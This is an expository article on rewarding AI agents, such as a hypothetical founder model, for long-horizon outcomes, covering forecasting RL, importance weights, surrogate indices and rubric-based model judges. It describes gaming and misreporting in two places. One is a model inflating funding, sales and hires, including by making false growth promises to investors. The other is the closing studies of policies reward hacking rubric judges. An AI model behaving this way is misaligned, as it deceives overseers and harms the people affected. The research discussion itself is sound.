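The standard GRPO algorithm had made the model overconfident. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, it gave a probability of exactly zero. The researchers attributed this to GRPO dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose, for example, that an event has a 10% chance, and that half the attempts in a group answer 0% and half answer 10%. Answering 0% earns an advantage of +0.005 when the event doesn't happen and −0.095 when it does. Without the division, the rare large penalty outweighs the frequent small gain over many such events, so the policy learns to answer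 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two advantages into +1 and −1. Because the gain comes nine times as often as the penalty, the policy then learns to answer 0%.

Removing the division cut the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% from 39.3% to 7.9%, but some answers then switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. The same distortion could affect a founder model. If attempts in a group faced the same market, the division could favour a gamble that usually brings a small gain but occasionally ruins the company.

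*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model, separate from the forecaster, to read later news and determine what had happened. The second model never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster could not learn to influence its verdicts. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the forecaster had given to the actual result, which punishes confident mistakes even more heavily than the Brier score does. After training on 5,120 questions, the model's Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.2472, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 0.1793. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.2111.

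All the training events in *Future-as-Label* were settled after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training text ended. Otherwise, the answers might already have been in that text, and hiding later news would be useless. The cutoff also limits how much waiting the method can avoid. The paper's forecasts covered only days or several weeks. Practising a forecast from 2019 about which companies would still be in business in 2026 would require a model trained on nothing written after 2019. A developer could train such a model, but it would not be the one the developer wants to improve.

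*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the wait for real outcomes to one day. Each evening, the system gives an agent questions about events that should be settled the following day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The agent searches the web and states a probability, and the system stores the complete attempt. The next evening, the system looks up the results, fills in the rewards and updates the policy. Over eight days, the forecasts of three small models generally became more accurate. The agents could look up betting odds, so they may partly have learned to find and use other people's forecasts.

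Even with a one-day delay, 35.65% of the questions had no available result when the system checked, so it discarded them. Han and colleagues describe longer delays as an unsolved problem.

### Why recorded decisions teach less than recorded events

*Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as "independent of the model", and the method depends on this. A forecast about an election does not change who wins. If a policy makes 16 forecasts, we can score them all against the one recorded result, along with every forecast by later models.

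A founder's decisions change what happens next. Suppose the records show that a company raised its price by 20% in March and had lost a tenth of its customers by June. They don't show how many customers would have stayed at the old price, so a model that would have kept it can't learn the result. If 16 attempts propose 16 different prices, the records contain a result for at most one of them. Forecasting has the same problem when people act on the forecasts. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues estimated what their model would have earned on Polymarket by assuming bets of one share per question, too small to affect prices much. Bets of a million dollars would have moved the prices used to calculate the profit.

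Comparing many companies helps only if those that made different decisions were otherwise similar. Companies that hire expensive executives may grow faster because of the executives, or they may hire them because they are already growing. A model can use the hire to forecast growth in both cases, but training it to decide whether to make the hire requires finding out which explanation is right. The Nigerian lottery made it possible to measure the effect of grants because chance alone determined which of the remaining semi-finalists received one, but founders rarely choose executives at random.

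### Reweighting old decisions

When the records do include varied decisions, and the probability of each one is known, there is a mathematical way to estimate how a new policy would have done. Let s₁ be the situation before the first decision, a₁ the decision, s₂ the situation that followed, and so on. Under a policy π, the probability of a complete record is

P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

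The P terms describe the world, including how customers react to a price, and the π terms describe the policy. Dividing the record's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one cancels the P terms, because customers react to the price and not to the policy that chose it. This leaves the *importance weight*:

w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_old(a_T | s_T)]

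Multiplying each recorded reward by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected reward. Suppose the old policy raised prices 20% of the time and the new one would do so 40% of the time. Companies that raised prices get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and the others get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The average weight is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, as it should be.

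This works well with one decision, but with many decisions the product of the ratios can become extremely large or small. If every ratio is 1.1, the weight after 100 decisions is about 13,800. If every ratio is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. Over the 90,000 actions involved in running a company for seven years, ratios of just 1.001 would give a weight of about 10³⁹, and ratios of 0.999 would give about 10⁻³⁹.

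The problem remains when a record mixes ratios above and below 1, as records do in practice. Suppose each decision has two options. The old policy chose each option half the time, and the new one chooses the first option 60% of the time, so each ratio is 1.2 or 0.8.

| Decisions in each record | Typical (median) weight | Records needed to match one company run by the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | about 1.5 |
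| 100 | 0.13 | about 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000000014 | about 10¹⁷ |

The last column uses the average squared weight, a standard rough measure of how much information reweighting loses. At 1,000 decisions, nearly every record has a weight close to zero, and the average weight stays at 1 only because of extremely rare records with enormous weights. A real collection of records would almost certainly contain none of these, so the estimate would be close to zero however good the new policy was.

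Algorithms such as GRPO avoid the explosion by giving each token its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios together. They also clip each ratio. In the GRPO runs of Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, the update stopped pushing a token's probability further once it had moved 20% in the direction that the reward favoured. Using separate ratios is a reasonable approximation when the attempts come from a policy only a few updates old. When the records come from a very different policy, separate ratios don't account for situations that the new policy would soon have reached but the old one never did.

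Records of human founders have three further problems. Nobody knows the probability that a founder would have made each decision, so the denominator of every ratio is a guess. If no founder in the records tried an action, there are no outcomes to reweight for that action. And the P terms cancel only if the world stays the same, but the computer start-ups of 1983 and 1985 suggest that it doesn't.

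### A founder's complete record

In 2025, users of the forum LessWrong discussed how much it might help to have better records. They were commenting on *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a post by the independent alignment researcher RogerDearnaley. He argues that developers should give models good values by training them to predict carefully chosen text, because reinforcement learning encourages a model to exploit any flaw in its scoring.

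Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, objected that reinforcement learning might be necessary for powerful abilities. The example on the forum was an AI that could devise an innovative business plan, found the company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Byrnes asked where the examples to imitate would come from if the plan had to be new. In an interview with Shapira, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes said he expects today's language models to plateau and more brain-like learning systems to overtake them.

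RogerDearnaley proposed recording every thought, word, email and action of a successful founder over several years. Reinforcement learning could then reward the founder's behaviour whenever a funding round closed, sales rose or a new employee did well. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict the record's text, with labels on the unwise or unethical passages and comments on what the founder should have done instead. RogerDearnaley conceded that one record would not be enough for reinforcement learning, but thought it might be a useful contribution.

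Byrnes replied that such records don't exist and can't, because founders have too many thoughts to write down and most of those thoughts aren't in words. Byrnes also pointed out that Jeff Bezos built Amazon without training on such records. Amazon was the first company Bezos founded, so he can't have learned the skill from the results of millions of earlier ones. In Byrnes's account, the brain does its own reinforcement learning by continually marking ideas as promising or unpromising, long before a company succeeds or fails. The example shows that some way of learning the skill exists, but it doesn't show how to build it.

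RogerDearnaley agreed that complete records were impractical, though emails, diaries and meeting transcripts might be available. RogerDearnaley thought an accurate simulation of a start-up and its market was equally impractical, and that developers would more likely build an AI adviser to chief executives first, then use it to gather the data for an automated chief executive. The alternative was a model capable enough to generalise from easier tasks.

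An adviser would solve some of the problems with human records. The developer could store the probability of each piece of advice, so the denominator of the ratio would be known. When two options seemed equally good, the adviser could choose between them at random, as the Nigerian lottery did on a larger scale. Thousands of companies could use it at once, including some that would later fail. The original proposal didn't include failed companies, and without them nobody can tell which of a successful founder's habits were also common among unsuccessful founders.

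The adviser would still miss the reasons that executives keep to themselves. Executives would also decide which advice to follow, so comparing companies that took the advice with companies that ignored it would have the same flaw as comparing companies that hired expensive executives with companies that didn't. The developer could instead compare companies by the advice they received, but that would measure the effect of giving advice to a human, not of letting a model run the company. The final results would still take seven years, so the developer would need an earlier measure for scoring the advice.

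## Early measures that stand in for the distant outcome

An early measure can replace a distant outcome in training if it predicts that outcome well enough. Suppose companies with many repeat customers after one year usually survive to year seven. A developer could then reward a model that acts as a founder for repeat customers at year one, instead of waiting six more years. Reinforcement learning uses value functions to make such predictions, and statistics uses a similar tool called the surrogate index.

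### Learning each prediction from the next one

Let V(s) be the value function's prediction for situation s. An algorithm could learn these predictions by waiting for each episode to end and comparing them with the result. *Temporal-difference learning* doesn't wait. When the policy moves from situation s_t to s_{t+1} and receives the reward R_{t+1}, the algorithm immediately adjusts its earlier prediction:

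V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α[R_{t+1} + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. The term in brackets is the algorithm's prediction after one more step minus its prediction before that step.

Suppose every successful company passes through three stages (a working prototype, a first customer and repeat orders) and then earns a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let all the predictions start at zero. The table shows the predictions after each of three successful companies.

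| | Prototype | First customer | Repeat orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| After company 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After company 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After company 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The first company's reward changes only the prediction for the last stage, repeat orders, which rises to 0.5. When the second company moves from its first customer to repeat orders, the prediction for "first customer" rises from 0 to 0.25, halfway to the prediction for repeat orders. The third company raises the prediction for "prototype" to 0.125 and the prediction for "first customer" to 0.5. If a fourth company wins its first customer, its predicted reward rises from 0.125 to 0.5, and the algorithm can credit the actions that won the customer without knowing how the company will end.

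The rule also lets a developer join pieces of different companies' histories. Records from a single year, covering companies of every age, would show how companies change in their first year, their second, and so on up to their seventh, so nobody would have to follow one company for all seven years. But this works only if the description of each situation includes everything in the past that affects the future. If the description is just "has repeat orders", the algorithm will give the same value to a company that earns a profit on those orders and one that loses money on them.

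Long chains of predictions are also hard to learn because the targets keep changing. In the example, the target for "first customer" was 0, then 0.5, then 0.75. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, calculated that a change in a prediction 32 steps away disturbs the current target 21.1 times as much when γ is 0.99 as when it is 0.9. They trained four value functions with horizons from 4 to 100 steps, and gave the longer-horizon functions what the shorter-horizon ones had learned about the game. This improved results in 40 of 57 Atari games. However, 100 steps cover only two days for a founder who takes 50 actions a day.

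### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A developer can also add bonuses for progress to the final reward. A carelessly designed bonus changes which behavior earns the most reward. If a founder model earns 0.01 for every new customer, it can collect the bonus repeatedly by signing up a customer, letting the customer leave, and signing up the same customer again.

*Potential-based reward shaping* prevents this by rewarding changes in a quantity Φ, the potential, which measures how promising a situation is. The bonus for moving from s_t to s_{t+1} is

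F = γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

If γ is 1 and Φ is 0.01 times the number of customers, winning thirty customers earns 0.3 and losing them costs 0.3. The discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the developer sets the potential of every final situation to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. A policy can't influence the situation it starts in, so the bonuses shift every policy's total by the same amount, and the policy that was best without them is still best. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999.

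The proof requires the episode to finish and the true reward to arrive. Suppose a developer stops each company's episode after one year and rewards the policy with the company's potential Φ at that point. The bonuses then no longer cancel, and the policy gets more reward for ending the year with a higher Φ, whatever happens afterwards. Reward shaping can therefore help with a long horizon, but the developer still has to wait for the true reward.

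### Progress signals from replayed games

A potential is useful only if it reflects real progress. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, studied this problem in Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build cities, research technologies and fight over hundreds of turns. The game displays a running score, but this can be a poor measure of progress because a player who invests in growth may be behind now and ahead later. The researchers compared pairs of positions in eight strategy games and found that the position with the higher current score led to the worse result in 8% to 68% of pairs, depending on the game. In the main version of Freeciv, this happened in 26% of pairs overall, falling from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last.

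To get a better signal, the researchers saved positions, had the game's built-in computer players finish each one several times, and averaged the final scores. They then trained a small language model to predict which of two positions would do better. On new pairs where the current score was misleading, it chose correctly 77.5% of the time. Five leading general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were right 26% to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When warned that scores could mislead, they reached at most 38%.

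The researchers converted the small model's choices into a potential and used it to train a Freeciv player. In the stage of training that began with 80 turns left, training with this potential raised the player's average final score by 8.94 points. Rewarding only the final score raised it by 5.04 points, and rewarding the current score raised it by 0.83. But the advantage had almost disappeared by the end of training, when the players played full 120-turn games.

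| Reward used in training | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Replay-trained potential only | 21.30 |
| Final score only | 23.21 |
| Current score | 23.29 |
| Final score early in the game, replay-trained potential later | 23.35 |

The potential was least accurate early in the game. Between turns 10 and 29 its correlation with the final score was about 0.1, compared with about 0.35 for the current score. For a founder model, an accurate potential would matter most in a company's first year, when the outcome is furthest away. Liu and colleagues could also restore a saved position and replay it, which nobody can do with a company.

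### The surrogate index

Statisticians developed surrogates for medical trials, where researchers might measure the size of a tumour because they can't wait to see how long patients live. One early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combined several into a single prediction of the long-run outcome:

index = E[Y | M, X]

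Y is the long-run outcome, M is the set of early measurements, and X is what the researchers knew about each person or company beforehand. The researchers use historical records that include Y to estimate an index, which is the average Y for given values of M and X. They then run a new experiment, measure M, and compare the average index of the treated group with that of the untreated group.

Suppose the records show that 30% of companies with at least 50 customers after a year survived to year seven, compared with 10% of the others. A developer gives an AI adviser to a random half of a new set of companies. After a year, 60% of the advised companies and 40% of the rest have at least 50 customers. The average index is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22% for the advised companies and 18% for the rest, so the adviser's estimated effect is to raise survival by four percentage points.

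The index shortens the experiment and reduces the number of companies it needs. At 5% significance and 80% power, distinguishing 22% survival from 18% directly would take about 1,560 companies in each group. Distinguishing 60% from 40% on the early measure takes about 94 in each group, because chance events between year one and year seven don't affect the comparison. This calculation treats the historical survival rates as exact.

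Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job-training experiment with nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's.

The method relies on three assumptions. The treatment must be random, at least among companies with the same background X. The early measurements must capture every way the treatment affects the outcome, which is called *surrogacy* or full mediation. Surrogacy would fail if the adviser also persuaded companies to take on loans that came due in year three. Finally, the relationship between the early measurements and the outcome must be the same in the records as in the experiment, which statisticians call *comparability*. Comparability would fail if companies with 50 customers had a 30%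 chance of survival in 2019 but only a 15% chance now.

A hidden common cause can break these assumptions even when the treatment works entirely through the early measurements. An energetic founder may win more customers and also be better at surviving a recession. Estimates based on the records would then overstate how much an additional customer helps. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) describes several such cases and reports that hidden causes biased the standard index in tests on data from Job Corps, an American job-training programme.

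### When a better measure means a worse outcome

Such errors can be large enough to reverse the conclusion. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the *surrogate paradox* as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The best-known example is a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular beats are more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed those beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* recounts that 755 patients received one of two drugs and 743 received a placebo. The trial ended early, after an average of 10 months, because the patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death.

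The paradox can arise without a harmful side effect. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how it could happen on a streaming service, where people with more free time watch more and keep their subscriptions longer. Suppose a new design leads 900 loyal subscribers to watch two more hours a week and 100 wavering subscribers to watch one hour less. Average viewing rises by 1.7 hours a week, but fewer people stay subscribed, because the loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway and some of the wavering ones now cancel.

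### How surrogates have performed on online platforms

Online businesses have tested surrogates more than anyone else, because they run thousands of randomised experiments a year and care about results that arrive after most of those experiments end.

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) worked with *The Boston Globe* to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers, chosen at random but with higher odds for those who seemed likely to cancel. The researchers used each subscriber's payments and reading over the first six months to predict revenue over 18 months, and from those predictions derived a rule for who should get the discount. Once the 18 months had passed, they derived a second rule from the actual revenue.

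The rule based on predictions earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the rule based on actual revenue, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more). Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount. A discount reduces revenue while it lasts and can raise it only later, by keeping subscribers who would otherwise have cancelled. The index also failed when it used only data from the first month, before the discount had ended.

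The result is encouraging, but the two rules made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, so the comparison depended on the other 28%, and a real difference of $20 would have been hard to rule out. The task was also easy, because the index only had to predict whether each subscriber was worth more with the discount or without it, not the size of the discount's effect.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, using 200 experiments on Netflix's recommendation algorithms that together tried 1,098 variations. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days. About 95% of the time, the prediction led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data.

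That figure overstates how well the index predicts, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so a method that always answered "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it. A more demanding test is to look at the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index. Of these, 79% had a significant benefit after 63 days, and none was significantly harmful. They included 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit. Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter experiments are worth these errors, since a company would need to run only about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed improvements and could run up to four times as many.

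*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. Microsoft, for example, had reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the measure they cared about.

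They did identify exceptions, mainly in pricing, in games that charge players aggressively, and in changes to the quality of content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two. Facebook removed some of the feed's quality checks for a random group of users, mainly checks that pushed down clickbait and pages full of advertising. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube made the opposite change, showing "trashy" and tabloid-style videos less prominently. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

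A company that judged these changes after a few weeks would have got both wrong. In each case, lower quality attracted attention quickly and drove people away slowly. Founders make many decisions like this, such as whether to release a product before it works properly.

It is hard to say how rare reversals are. The workshop's experts suspected that published studies exaggerate how common they are, because reversals make interesting papers. But platforms usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long experiments that remain mostly test modest changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. A company can check its surrogate with even a few of these experiments.

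An effect can also keep its sign but change in size. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of extra advertising after one year could be more than twice those after two months. Estimates of the long-run effects from ordinary records, instead of the experiment, were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is discouraging for a developer whose evidence about founders comes almost entirely from such records.

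Even where surrogates work well enough to guide decisions, their assumptions may be false. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using the first 20 days to predict results on day 55. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relationships were linear, treatment effects would follow the same trend over time as ordinary activity, but the trends differed (p = 0.000023). The researchers propose predicting a new experiment's long-run effect from the most similar past experiments. To use this method for companies, a developer would first need many completed seven-year experiments.

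### Optimising funding, sales and hires

Suppose a developer builds a surrogate index for companies from three measurements after one year: money raised, sales and number of employees. It is easy to see why each might predict survival. Investors examine a company before funding it, customers buy things they want, and a growing company needs staff. But a model trained to raise the index could raise all three in ways that harm the company:

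- **Funding:** The model can promise investors growth that the company can't deliver, or accept terms that let them force a sale when it misses a target.
- **Sales:** The model can sell for $80 a product that costs $100 to supply. Ten thousand orders a month would look like success while losing $200,000 a month.
- **Hires:** If each employee costs $150,000 a year, $6 million pays ten people for four years. The model can hire 40, and the money will last one year.

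Combining funding, headcount and sales into one index gives limited protection, because a rise in one can raise the others. The funding pays for new employees and discounted sales, and the rising sales attract more funding. All three may keep rising until the money runs out. The developer could add the profit margin on each sale to the index to detect the discounting, but the model could then increase the margin by cutting customer support.

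This can happen even if the index is right about the past. In the earlier example, 30% of companies with 50 customers survived, but those companies had mostly won their customers by making something people would pay for. A model that gives its product away can reach 50 customers nearly every time. The index would still predict 30% survival, even if the true rate for such companies were 5%. One of the workshop's experts gave a similar example from online platforms. A company might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

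Optimising an imperfect surrogate can still improve the outcome. Suppose each business plan's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans will have a score of about 4.6 and a quality of about 2.3. Half of the apparent gain is error, but the plan is still much better than a typical one. The outcome gets worse when the model can increase the error directly and doing so lowers quality, as with the cheap sales. A model that can choose any action has many more opportunities to do this than *The Boston Globe*'s rule, which could only choose whether to offer a discount.

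A developer can reduce the risk by limiting how far the policy moves from the behaviour in the records, and by continuing to check the surrogate as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues kept some randomness in a second round of discounts so that they could update their rule if subscribers' behaviour changed. But fully checking a surrogate for seven-year survival still takes seven years. Checking after two or three years would catch the company that runs out of money but not the one whose reputation declines slowly.

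The favourable evidence suggests that early measures can guide many of a founder's routine choices, such as which of two web pages to use. But almost all of it concerns small changes to mature products that researchers observed for months. The workshop's experts warned that simple surrogates may perform poorly for a new product or a radical change, and a start-up usually involves both. The California study covers nine years, but nobody had optimised the job programme for employment in its first six quarters. Some important decisions, such as which market to enter, may not affect any measurement for a long time, and until then a developer can score them only by using people's or models' opinions.

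## Grading vague work with rubrics, model judges and human approval

The simplest way to turn an opinion into a reward is to ask a judge for a mark out of ten. But two judges may give the same business plan a 6 for unrelated reasons, and the mark doesn't show which parts were good. Researchers have tried to make rewards more precise with *rubrics*, lists of specific criteria for a good answer. A *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's work, checks the answer against each criterion.

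### From a list of criteria to a reward

Someone first has to write the criteria for each task. Experts did this for *PRBench* (2025), a collection of legal and financial tasks. Training may require rubrics for thousands of tasks, so developers often have a language model write them, sometimes with a good reference answer to work from. Each criterion also gets a weight. The policy attempts the task, the judge decides which criteria the attempt meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight:

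R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here w₁ is the first criterion's weight, and c₁ is 1 if the judge decides that the attempt meets that criterion and 0 if not. The algorithm then updates the policy as it would after a unit test, which amounts to a rubric with a single criterion.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding a common mistake at 0.9. Suppose a developer applies these weights to four plans for a company that repairs coffee machines for cafés.

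| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific type of customer and their problem | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Works out the price and cost of one repair | 1.0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Compares the company with two competitors | 0.7 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Estimates the number of cafés in the area | 0.3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Avoids sales forecasts it can't support | 0.9 | yes | no | no | no |
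| **Reward** | | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| **Advantage (GRPO)** | | +0.84 | −0.28 | +0.96 | −1.52 |

Only Plan A has a believable sales forecast, which is worth 0.9, but the update favours Plan C slightly more because comparing competitors and counting cafés are together worth 1.0. The developer may not have intended those two criteria to outweigh a believable forecast.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that adding up points can also give very different answers the same reward. In this example, a plan that works out the cost of a repair but ignores competitors and the number of cafés would tie with a plan that covers those two but ignores the cost. They propose estimating how well each criterion separates good answers from bad ones, as some exam designers do with test questions. Gunjal and colleagues tried a simpler method,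 in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark. In their experiments, this worked better than adding up fixed weights, but it makes it harder to see why a plan scored well.

Grading with a model judge can be cheap. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps on around 320 prompts.

### Experiments outside mathematics and code

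Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Language models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on a judge's marks out of ten, given without a rubric. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than this baseline. On multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher.

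The smaller gain, on the multiple-choice questions, is better evidence because those questions have known answers. GPT-4o-mini provided both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this particular model tends to score highly. The researchers also work for Scale AI, which sells training data and has a commercial interest in the method.

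In a second comparison, which used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training, reference answers mattered a good deal. Training with rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, about the same as training with the doctors' rubrics (34.8%). The score was 32.0% when the model wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, and 23.9% when there was no rubric. For the task of founding a company, a developer could use the plans of successful companies as reference answers, but some of those companies succeeded by luck.

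*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment to grading a business plan, in which models were trained to write research plans. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of 6,872 published machine learning papers. The model being trained was given only the goal, and a frozen copy of the original model graded its plans using the criteria and seven general guidelines. In early runs the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on every criterion. The researchers therefore penalised plans over 750 words.

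Then 25 human experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original model's. They considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan. But they found the trained model's plans less feasible in 64% of comparisons and less clear to carry out in 56%.

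This is good evidence that rubric rewards can improve plans in the opinion of experts who had no part in the training. In 73% of cases, the experts also expected the trained model's plans to lead to better results, but nobody carried out the plans to check.

### Three targets that are easy to confuse

A plan can score well with a model judge, win an expert's approval or work in practice, but success at one doesn't guarantee the others. Most studies of model judges compare them with experts, and the results vary widely.

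Some model judges score work much as experts do. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several model judges scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, while the experts' correlation with one another was 0.57. *BizSage* (2026) reports correlations above 0.75 between GPT-4o's scores for 100 pieces of business research and the average scores of five people with doctoral-level training. Model judges can still be too generous. All the judges in *Idea2Plan* (2025) wrongly passed criteria more often than they wrongly failed them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that model judges gave most ideas similar, fairly high marks, including weak ideas that experts marked harshly.

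Experts disagree about business ideas, so it isn't clear which expert a model judge should agree with. For *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas based on patents. The experts' agreement on whether customers needed the product was −0.23 for language-technology ideas and 0.05 for materials chemistry, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed more about which ideas were in the better half. A judge that had only the rubric often agreed with the experts no better than chance. Showing it one expert's earlier scores helped it predict that expert's other scores. A developer could use this to imitate a particular investor, but would still have to find out whether that investor judges ideas well.

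Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether expert approval of a research idea predicts how well it works. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, all on language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas and an AI system generated 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project. Other experts had scored the ideas beforehand, and a new group of reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

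| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, experts had rated the AI ideas higher on every measure, but that lead disappeared once there were results. Most correlations between the ideas' earlier and later scores were weak. Some of the first reviewers had explicitly assumed that the method would work. Later reviewers could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high costs that the earlier reviews had overlooked.

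The study was small, covered only new ways of prompting language models, and used an AI system from 2024. The final scores were also expert opinions, although the experts were judging actual results. Even so, these projects took about three months, and the link between approval and success is unlikely to be stronger for a company that takes seven years. The judges in the Nigerian business-plan competition could not predict which businesses would survive.

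A little arithmetic shows why agreement between judges and experts says so little about success. Let a be the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' scores, and b the correlation between the experts' scores and later success. The judge's correlation with success must then lie in the range

ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If the judge's correlation with the experts is 0.59, as in *InsightPro*, and the experts' correlation with success is 0.2, the judge's correlation with success could be anywhere from −0.67 to 0.91. The judge could therefore be much better than the experts or much worse than guessing. If it agreed with the experts perfectly, its correlation with success would be exactly 0.2, so making a judge more like the experts can bring it up to their level but no further. To learn whether it's better than they are, the developer needs to know how the companies turned out.

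### How training exploits a judge

A judge that agrees well with experts at the start of training may stop agreeing with them later, because training changes the answers it grades. For example, a judge might credit a plan with comparing two competitors whenever the plan names both. A plan that only lists the names would then get the same reward as one that compares them, so training would not push the policy to learn the harder skill of comparison.

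*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this happens. The researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies checked the answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share that all three models rejected.

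With the weak judge, the share of false credit rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge had agreed with a majority of the three models on 83% of medical criteria when grading the untrained model's answers, but training made its remaining errors far more important. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The most common mistake, about a third of the cases, was to pass an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

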